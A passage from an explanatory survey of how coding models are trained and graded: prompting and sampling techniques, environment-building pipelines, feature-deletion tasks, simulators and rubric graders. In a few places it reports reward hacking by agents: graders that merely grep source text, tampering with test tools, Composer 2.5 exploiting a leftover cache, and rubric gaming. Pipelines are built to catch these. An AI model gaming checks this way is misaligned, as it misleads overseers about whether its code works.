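SlopCodeBench's anti-slop prompt did work, but it listed specific bad habits and replaced a prompt that didn't mention quality. In Kadam's maintainability tasks, even the single-attempt prompt included a quality requirement, so the extra instruction had less to add. The results are a reason to doubt that general requests for good code help, but they don't show that all prompting is useless.

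#### The analyzer loop

In the analyzer loop, the model gets up to three findings per round, and the system keeps a revision only if it has fewer findings and passes the public tests. The loop removed more than 60% of the issues found in single-attempt code. But the grading model rated the loop's code lower than best-of-four's on all four models, and complexity did not consistently improve. The trained Gemma models described earlier also improved mainly on the issue count.

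The loop also lowered the success rate on HumanEval+ by up to 9.9 points compared with a single attempt, even though every revision had to pass the public tests. No technique detectably changed correctness on programming contests held after the models' training data ended, though a loss of less than about six points could have gone unnoticed. HumanEval+ is old enough that the models have probably seen it, and the strongest ones already scored near the maximum.

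#### Larger budgets

With 8 or 16 calls, the only methods without training that beat best-of-n on the issue count were the analyzer loop and, in one case, retrieval. But on both Gemma models, best-of-n passed fewer of HumanEval+'s hidden tests as it drew more solutions. The shop example shows how this can happen. Suppose one solution is the short version of `total` with `>` and another is a wordier version with the correct `>=`. Both pass the three original tests, so the ranker picks the tidier one, which is wrong, and drawing more solutions creates more chances for this mistake.

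### One winner among 66 techniques

Kadam then tested 66 techniques from the literature on Gemma 4 31B, with at most 16 calls per task. Of these, 51 beat a single attempt on every measure of the quality they targeted. Only CodeChain was clearly better than best-of-n at about four calls on its main measure, while 22 techniques were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would produce about two wins, so CodeChain's may not be real.

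A four-call baseline is harsh on techniques that use one call and lenient on those that use eight. Kadam therefore also compared each family of techniques with best-of-n using a similar number of calls, this time counting any improvement on all the target measures, however small, as a win. The number of winners rose only from 16 to 19.

Two studies of smaller models support the main result. İşcan (2026), in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, tried 26 ways of selecting, checking or repairing programs written by models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. None beat best-of-n with the same amount of computation. On 16 of 30 hard tasks, 16 attempts didn't include a single correct program, so there was no correct program to select. Recovering correct programs that the grading software had thrown away did help, for example when a function was named `Add` instead of `add`.

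Kadam compared methods using the same number of calls, but calls can differ greatly in length. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) instead compared methods using the same number of generated tokens, on mathematics problems. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, it did worse than with repeated sampling.

### What Kadam's comparison leaves open

Kadam, the study's only author, works for Cerby, which paid for the study. The human raters were Kadam and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 was the main grading model and also one of the models being tested, although a second grading model from OpenAI gave similar overall results. The quality scores also include programs that don't work, so a technique could look tidier by producing short programs that fail.

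Most of the tasks were short Python functions, and the 66-way comparison used one mid-sized open model. On DeepSWE, Kadam measured only correctness. The only clear effects there were on Opus 5.5, where planning, retrieval, Self-Refine and the analyzer loop each lowered the share of tasks resolved by 7 to 9 points compared with a single run. These results don't show which technique best keeps a growing program manageable.

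The main experiment also didn't include a technique focused on using failed tests to repair code. Menet and colleagues' LeetCode result shows that such feedback can produce solutions that best-of-n would almost never draw. Kadam's results are therefore stronger evidence against asking a model to criticise its own code than against giving it new information.

The study is even weaker evidence about large-scale training inside AI companies. Its training runs took from several hours to a few days and used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains only a small set of added weights. A company can train for much longer, on whole projects and with richer rewards. Across 13 current models, those that solved more contest problems also tended to write code with fewer analyzer issues (a correlation of −0.96). Something in how companies develop stronger models therefore seems to make the code tidier too,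 but the correlation doesn't show whether the cause is quality rewards, better data or more computation.

Training can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't beat best-of-n at an equal number of calls. Best-of-eight costs a user about eight times as much as a single attempt on every task, while a company pays for training once. If a trained model's first attempt were as good as the old model's best of eight, users would save most of that cost. To show that quality training achieves this, a company would have to compare the two on measures that were not part of the reward.

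## Building what is needed to test more systems

Tests can supply a reward or check a patch only if the project runs and the grader works. Automated pipelines now build environments by the hundred thousand, mainly for software that runs on one machine and behaves the same way every time. Other software takes more preparation to test well.

### Making one environment

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, give figures for each step of the process. They started with 29.5 million pull requests on GitHub and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages:

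| Requirement | Pull requests left | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Resolves a reported issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Project has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Installs, and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Issue is clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Gives the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

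The biggest proportional loss comes at installation. The online shop might need a particular version of Python, a database library and a testing tool, and a newer version of the library might break the shop. Badertdinov and colleagues had an agent install each project in a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The agent read the project's files, tried to install the project, read the error messages and tried again until the tests ran. Common causes of failure included the wrong version of a language, a missing system library and a private package store that required a password.

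They also tested the agent on 103 projects with known working installations. A fixed three-step procedure succeeded 12.1% of the time. The best agent succeeded 27.1% of the time with one attempt and 62.7% with ten. For the full collection, they gave each project one attempt, because moving on to another project produced more tasks for the same money than retrying.

The tests then have to give the same results every time. A test that depends on today's date might pass in the morning and fail after midnight, which would reward or punish a model at random. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times and dropped it if any result changed. A test command can also finish without an error even though it ran no tests, so the pipeline in KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests.

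Task descriptions can be unclear because programmers often write issues for colleagues who already know the project. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore had three language models judge each issue and kept it only if all three found it clear. In a comparison with human annotations, 83% of the issues flagged using their prompt were unclear, but only about a tenth of the unclear issues were flagged. Using three models may catch more, but many unclear tasks probably remain.

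KwaiKAT has a model write a new description from the human fix and its tests, including any names that the solution must use. This would have prevented the false fail in pylint, where the tests required a function name that was not in the issue. However, a description based on the fix can reveal it. Badertdinov and colleagues used a similar method on 509 pull requests, and a judging model classified 23.0% of the descriptions as revealing some details of the implementation and 2.4% as revealing the solution itself.

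#### Checking and isolating the grader

A grader should reject the original code and accept the human fix. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, found that agents sometimes meet this requirement without running the program. For the shop's delivery bug, an agent could write a grader that searches the source file for some text:

```text
grep ">= 50" shop.py
```

This command fails on the original code and succeeds on the fix, but it also accepts a patch that only adds `>= 50` in a comment, and it rejects the correct condition `not goods < 50`. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a grader that distinguished the original code from the fix 85.0% of the time. The rate fell to 77.8% when Chen and colleagues excluded graders like this one. In their pipeline, a model inspects each grader, and the agent has to keep working if the model finds such a shortcut.

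Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes stricter checks for the training tasks of Beam, the company's coding model. One agent lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then looks for incomplete solutions that pass them. Another looks for valid solutions that the tests reject. Audits found both faults in SWE-bench, but Reflection AI looks for them before training. The checks still depend on the judgement of language models.

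Reflection AI and KwaiKAT both delete the project's change history so that the agent being trained can't find the human fix in it. Reflection AI also grades each patch in a separate environment, so the grade isn't affected if the agent has tampered with the testing tool in its own copy.

### Running thousands of copies

Each attempt in reinforcement learning needs its own copy of the environment. A batch of 64 issues with eight attempts at each, as in CodeLift's training, needs 512 copies.

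Cursor works on a much larger scale. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, each copy, or pod, is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can run a full set of development tools, including a browser. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of pods in each cluster of machines and start more than 500 per second, so it could start that batch of 512 in about a second. It can also save a pod's files and memory mid-task, so a crash doesn't waste hours of work. All internet traffic passes through a service that limits which outside systems an agent can affect.

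Reflection AI's training run produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about 41 per second on average. These covered mathematics and other tasks as well as programming.

Smaller experiments are affordable. The developers of *Orchard* estimated the cost of running 128 sandboxes, isolated copies with two processor cores each, for 240 hours:

| Arrangement | Total | Per sandbox-hour |
|---|---|---|
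| Orchard on spare cloud capacity that the provider can reclaim | $673 | $0.02 |
| Orchard on ordinary cloud machines | $3,362 | $0.11 |
| Hosted service from Daytona or E2B | $7,078 | $0.23 |

These figures leave out the graphics processors that run and train the model.

### Automated production and its cost

Reusing a working environment makes it possible to create many tasks with less work. According to *MEnvAgent* (2026), SWE-smith does this by inserting bugs into the code of a limited set of environments. In the shop, it could change `>=` to `>` and use a test that now fails to grade the repair. *SWE-MILE* (2026) reports that SWE-smith has produced tens of thousands of tasks. However, artificial bugs may be unlike those that programmers make, and a small set of projects gives a model little variety.

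Most of the newer pipelines use real changes from many projects. The first version of SWE-rebench, described in *SWE-rebench* (2025), was an early example. In 2026, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, described a large Python collection called OpenSWE, and *DockSmith* (2026) presented a model trained specifically to build environments. The published figures are:

| Source | Environments | Projects | Success rate | Cost |
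|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-rebench* | 21,336 | 3,468 | – | – |
| *DockSmith* | over 30,000 | over 15,000 | – | – |
| Badertdinov and colleagues | 32,079 | 3,617 | about 20% of projects | $0.09 per project tried |
| Fu and colleagues | 45,320 | 12,800 | 8% of pull requests | $20 per environment |
| KwaiKAT | over 100,000 | – | 57% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 807,693 | over 52,000 | 76% of pull requests | – |

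The success rates measure different things. Badertdinov and colleagues made one attempt at each project and ran its full test suite. Chen and colleagues used a model trained for the job and let it revise its work for up to 100 turns and write a new test if the existing ones were hard to run. Their standard was easier to meet, so the 76% doesn't show that installation is nearly solved. KwaiKAT raised its rate from 16.5% by giving its agent templates and a library of installations that had worked before.

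The costs aren't comparable either. The $0.09 covers only the model's work on installation, and one installation can serve many tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues also needed about 26,400 hours of computing to check the tasks, and the finished environments take up 26 TiB of storage. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 building environments, using 64 machines for about two weeks. They then spent $576,000 sampling attempts and selecting tasks of suitable difficulty, which left about 9,000 useful environments. Together, the two costs come to about $163 per useful environment.

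Reflection AI discarded tasks on a similar scale, cutting several million candidates to nearly one million across all subjects. A collection's raw size is therefore a poor guide to how much of it is worth using.

Better collections can improve the models trained on them. Fu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts from OpenSWE, and it resolved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The same model trained on SWE-rebench resolved 50.2%. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 2.6 points. These results measure only whether patches pass tests.

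KwaiKAT considers code quality when it selects attempts for a model to imitate. It scores how small the patch is, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it bypasses something the project already has. It then removes or gives less weight to attempts that passed by taking a shortcut. It doesn't report how this affects the quality of the model's code.

Automated environment building also works better for some kinds of software than others. In Chen and colleagues' trial, their own model built 85% of the Python environments but only 57.5% of those in C and C++. Scientific software also needs special treatment. *EnvAgent* (2026) describes a system that produced runnable environments for 66.7% to 90.7% of 54 scientific projects, depending on the model, while two simpler methods did so for 37.0% to 51.9%. An environment that runs may still give incorrect scientific results.

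### Making tasks by deleting features

A project's history can supply only a limited number of tasks, and most past changes are small. Another way to create tasks is to delete a feature from a project and have the model rebuild it, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. The project must already have many tests, and the agent that deletes the feature must leave the rest of the project working.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, partly because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. Cursor used several methods to make harder problems, including feature deletion.

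Reflection AI uses the same method with more safeguards. After the deletion, the project's remaining tests must pass and the deleted feature's tests must fail. Restoring the original code must make them pass again. The hidden tests check how the parts work together, so the new version can have a different internal design. Agents also look for leftovers of the deleted code, such as the cache that Composer 2.5 exploited to recover information.

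*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) extends the idea by having agents reconstruct entire projects. It provides 10,159 environments, averaging about 206 tests each.

Rebuilding a deleted feature requires design decisions that a one-line repair doesn't, so these tasks give a model more chances to write sloppy code. A reward based only on tests won't discourage sloppy code. Feature deletion works only on software that already has good tests.

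### Forty hours for one task

FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of mergeable code, is at the other extreme. Each of its 150 tasks took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time, for a total of at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. At that rate, the 32,079 tasks of SWE-rebench V2 would take one person about 640 years.

Much of the time goes into the rubric. Lu and colleagues explain that each maintainer writes four different solutions, intended to score from 0% to 100%, to check that the rubric separates good work from mediocre work. An experienced colleague reviews the task, followed by a Cognition researcher. Researchers also solve a random selection of tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

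Automated checks can confirm that a grader accepts the human fix, but they can't easily determine which of two working patches a maintainer would prefer. A reward for tidy code depends on that judgement, which takes the most work to obtain.

### Old code without tests

Most of these pipelines skip projects without tests, although such projects may need them most. A programmer can begin with a characterization test, which records what the program does now. For the shop, the test might run `total` on 1,000 baskets from past orders and save the results. After someone tidies the code, the test runs the same baskets again and reports any difference.

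Recording the output of sloppy code makes the code much safer to clean up, because a good refactoring should leave every recorded result unchanged. This is easy to set up for a function that always gives the same output for the same input. If the output contains the time or a random order number, someone has to remove those values or hold them constant first.

The recording also includes existing bugs, which is why Beck objects to pasting a program's output into a test. This matters less here if the test's stated purpose is to detect changes rather than define correct behaviour. When a result differs from the recording, a person has to decide whether the difference is an improvement.

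*ProgramGym* (2026) uses a related idea to make training tasks, in which an agent has to write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one. It creates tests for 1,648 such existing programs through the interface a user would see. The tests run 73% of the original code on average, and some of the rest can't be reached through that interface. The work took 136.77 billion tokens, or about 83 million per program. Behaviour can therefore be recorded for many programs, but recording it thoroughly takes a lot of computation.

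### Graphical interfaces

A test of a graphical interface has to click, type and check what appears. Browser automation tools such as Playwright and Selenium can do this reliably if the programmer knows how the page is built. For example, a script for an online shop might click the button labelled "Pay" and check that a receipt appears. That script would fail if someone renamed the button "Buy now".

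Liang and colleagues, who tested agent-built web applications in a browser, discuss several alternatives. Recording a person's actions and replaying them is easy, but the recordings break when the application changes. Random clicking takes little effort but covers few of the application's functions. Their system, TDDev, has a language model read a structured description of the current page and write the next Playwright command. The model can look for a way to pay even if the button's name or position is different each time.

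This flexibility requires a model call at every step. A weak model can also misuse a working page and report a fault, as Qwen3.5 did in their experiment. A tester that reads a description of the page can miss purely visual problems, such as a picture covering the button. Comparing screenshots would catch these problems, but would also flag harmless changes in fonts or spacing.

### Faults that depend on timing

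Badertdinov and colleagues limit their collection to software that fits in one container. This leaves out many distributed systems, in which several programs work together by exchanging messages. Some faults in such systems appear only when events happen in a particular order. Suppose the shop has one lamp left and two customers buy it at almost the same moment:

```text
customer A's order reads the stock: 1
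customer B's order reads the stock: 1
customer A's order sets the stock to 0
customer B's order sets the stock to 0
```

The shop has sold the same lamp twice. Each order has two steps, so the steps of the two orders can run in six possible sequences, and four of them cause this error. The two steps in an order are so close together that an ordinary test might run thousands of times without a failure. With ten steps per order, there would be 184,756 sequences.

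Deterministic simulation makes such faults repeatable. All parts of the system run inside a program that controls the clock, the network and the order of events. The program chooses the order with a random number generator, so starting the generator from the same number, called a seed, reproduces the same run. The test tries many seeds and checks a rule, such as that the shop never sells more lamps than it has. If a seed exposes an error, an agent can repair the code and run that seed again. Simulated time can also skip ahead, so testing a 30-second delay doesn't have to take 30 seconds.

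The main difficulty is designing the system so that every part gets its time, random numbers and messages from the simulator. This is much easier in a new system than in an old one, and it may be impossible with an outside database. The method also misses errors that break no stated rule and faults that the simulator doesn't model, such as a disk that reports saving data it has lost.

Without such control, the usual way of building environments tends to filter out this kind of software. If a test catches the double sale in some runs but not others, a pipeline that requires stable results will discard it.

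### Software tied to hardware

A simulator can replace the shop's card terminal by accepting the same commands and returning the same bytes. Developers can run thousands of copies of it and use them to imitate rare events, such as a lost connection in the middle of a payment.

However, the simulator is only as accurate as its author's understanding of the terminal. If the author reverses the two bytes of an amount, as the model did in the earlier example, the shop's program can pass every test and still charge the wrong sum on a real terminal. Simulators also tend to leave out details such as electrical noise, worn parts and small differences in timing.

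A hardware rig avoids this by connecting the real device to a computer that sends it inputs and measures its responses. Rigs are slow and hard to duplicate. If a payment takes ten seconds and each patch needs 20 payments, one rig would need over 28 hours to grade a training batch of 512 patches. It makes more sense to use the simulator for every attempt and the rig for a small sample or for the final version. Developers can also check the simulator against recordings from the real device. A rig tests only the devices connected to it, which may behave differently from older models that customers still use.

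### Services that depend on outside parties

The shop also relies on a payment company. A stand-in service replaces it during testing so that the coding agent doesn't charge real cards thousands of times. The stand-in accepts the same requests as the real service and either returns a prepared answer, such as "approved" or "declined", or doesn't reply.

KwaiKAT built such services in bulk to train agents that use many kinds of tools. Its report describes the problems with three alternatives. Real services are hard to use at scale because of permissions, security and unreliable connections. A language model that simulates the service may invent facts or forget what has already happened. Hand-built stand-ins are reliable but expensive.

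KwaiKAT's system turns published descriptions of tools into small working programs with prepared data, and succeeds more than 90% of the time. It used these programs and a set of real tasks to generate millions of candidate tasks, and kept over 100,000. Some tasks in early versions called functions the program didn't have or contradicted its prepared data. The system now checks that each program starts, that the task matches it, and that the scoring works.

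Cursor has an easier version of the problem because it owns one of the services its agent depends on. It runs a separate copy of its backend for training, so tools such as code search work as they do for customers.

Tests that use a stand-in can't detect changes in the real service. If the payment company adds a new kind of refusal, every test will still pass, and the problem will go unnoticed until a customer's payment fails. Many providers offer test accounts, and running a few tests against one every day would catch some of these changes.

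### Grading a patch without running it

If a project is too hard to run, a language model can still read the patch. Asking it simply whether the patch is correct gives it little to go on, because it sees only the changed lines. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* instead has an agent explore the project first and write a rubric for the task. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model, which sees the patch but not the project, then marks each criterion as met or not:

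```text
score = weights of the criteria met / all weights
```

For the shop's delivery bug, a rubric might give these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Change `>` to `>=` | Add `if goods == 50: return 50` | Add `if prices == [50]: return 50` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any order totalling 50 has free delivery | 3 | met | met | not met |
| Orders below 50 still pay 5 | 3 | met | met | met |
| Existing tests are unchanged | 2 | met | met | met |
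| No unnecessary special case | 1 | met | not met | not met |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.89** | **0.56** |

All three patches pass the shop's four tests, but the rubric distinguishes between the clean repair, the clumsy one, and the patch that fits only the test.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, measured how well such scores agree with tests. They used 7,291 patches that 15 systems had written for SWE-bench Verified. When a passing and a failing patch for the same task were compared, the passing one scored higher about 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. On 27% of the tasks that had both kinds of patch, every passing patch scored higher than every failing one, and on 9% the rubric did no better than chance.

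Writing a rubric typically cost 25 cents, and grading a patch cost half a cent. Both are far less than the $20 Fu and colleagues spent per environment, although an environment gives direct evidence of what the code does.

The errors matter more for individual patches than for averages. Gerek and colleagues found that 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one, and 7.8% of the passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. The human fixes averaged 0.81, but nearly one in ten scored below 0.5. Some disagreements came from faulty tests, and others from defects that show up when the program runs but are hard to see in a patch.

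Scores also depend on which rubric the agent writes. Few verdicts changed when the same model graded a patch again with the same rubric, but when the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, the patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Small differences in score between patches therefore mean little unless both were graded with the same rubric.

Comparisons of whole systems were more reliable. Gerek and colleagues ranked the 15 systems using only the rubric scores of their failing patches, and the order was almost the same as the ranking by issues resolved (a correlation of 0.97). A company could use rubrics to compare agents on its own projects, even if it can't run all of those projects.

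Agreement with tests isn't evidence that a rubric measures tidiness. The criteria about side effects, such as weakened tests and unnecessary changes to dependencies, hardly predicted test results. That is reasonable, since a restrained patch can still be wrong, but it means that maintainers would have to check whether those criteria are sound, because tests can't. A model trained with a rubric as its reward could also learn to write patches that look convincing to the grader but don't work.

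### Who pays and what is open

Companies that train models or sell computing do much of this work. Alibaba's Qwen team built SWE-Universe, and Nebius, a cloud company, built SWE-rebench V2. Reflection AI also buys tasks from specialist suppliers. It considers these tasks difficult and high-quality but expensive, and says existing open collections needed heavy filtering for a model as strong as Beam. It found that only its own pipelines produced enough good tasks.

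Public and charitable money also helps fund this work. *R2E-Gym* (2025), an earlier collection of training tasks, acknowledges grants from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, as well as industrial sponsors.

Many tasks, and some of the tools for building them, are publicly available. Badertdinov and colleagues released their 32,079 tasks with ready-made containers, the code that built them, and over 120,000 further tasks with installation instructions. Fu and colleagues released all 45,320 OpenSWE environments and the system that produced them, and Microsoft Research released Orchard. Other collections are only partly public. Fu and colleagues list 100,000 tasks for Scale-SWE, of which about 20,000 are public.

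Cognition doesn't plan to publish FrontierCode's tasks, because models could then be trained on the answers, but other developers can have their models evaluated on them. Outside researchers therefore can't use the benchmark's maintainer-written rubrics for training. The open collections contain tens of thousands of tasks that can be used to reward a patch for passing tests, but far fewer that can be used to reward a patch that a maintainer would want to keep.
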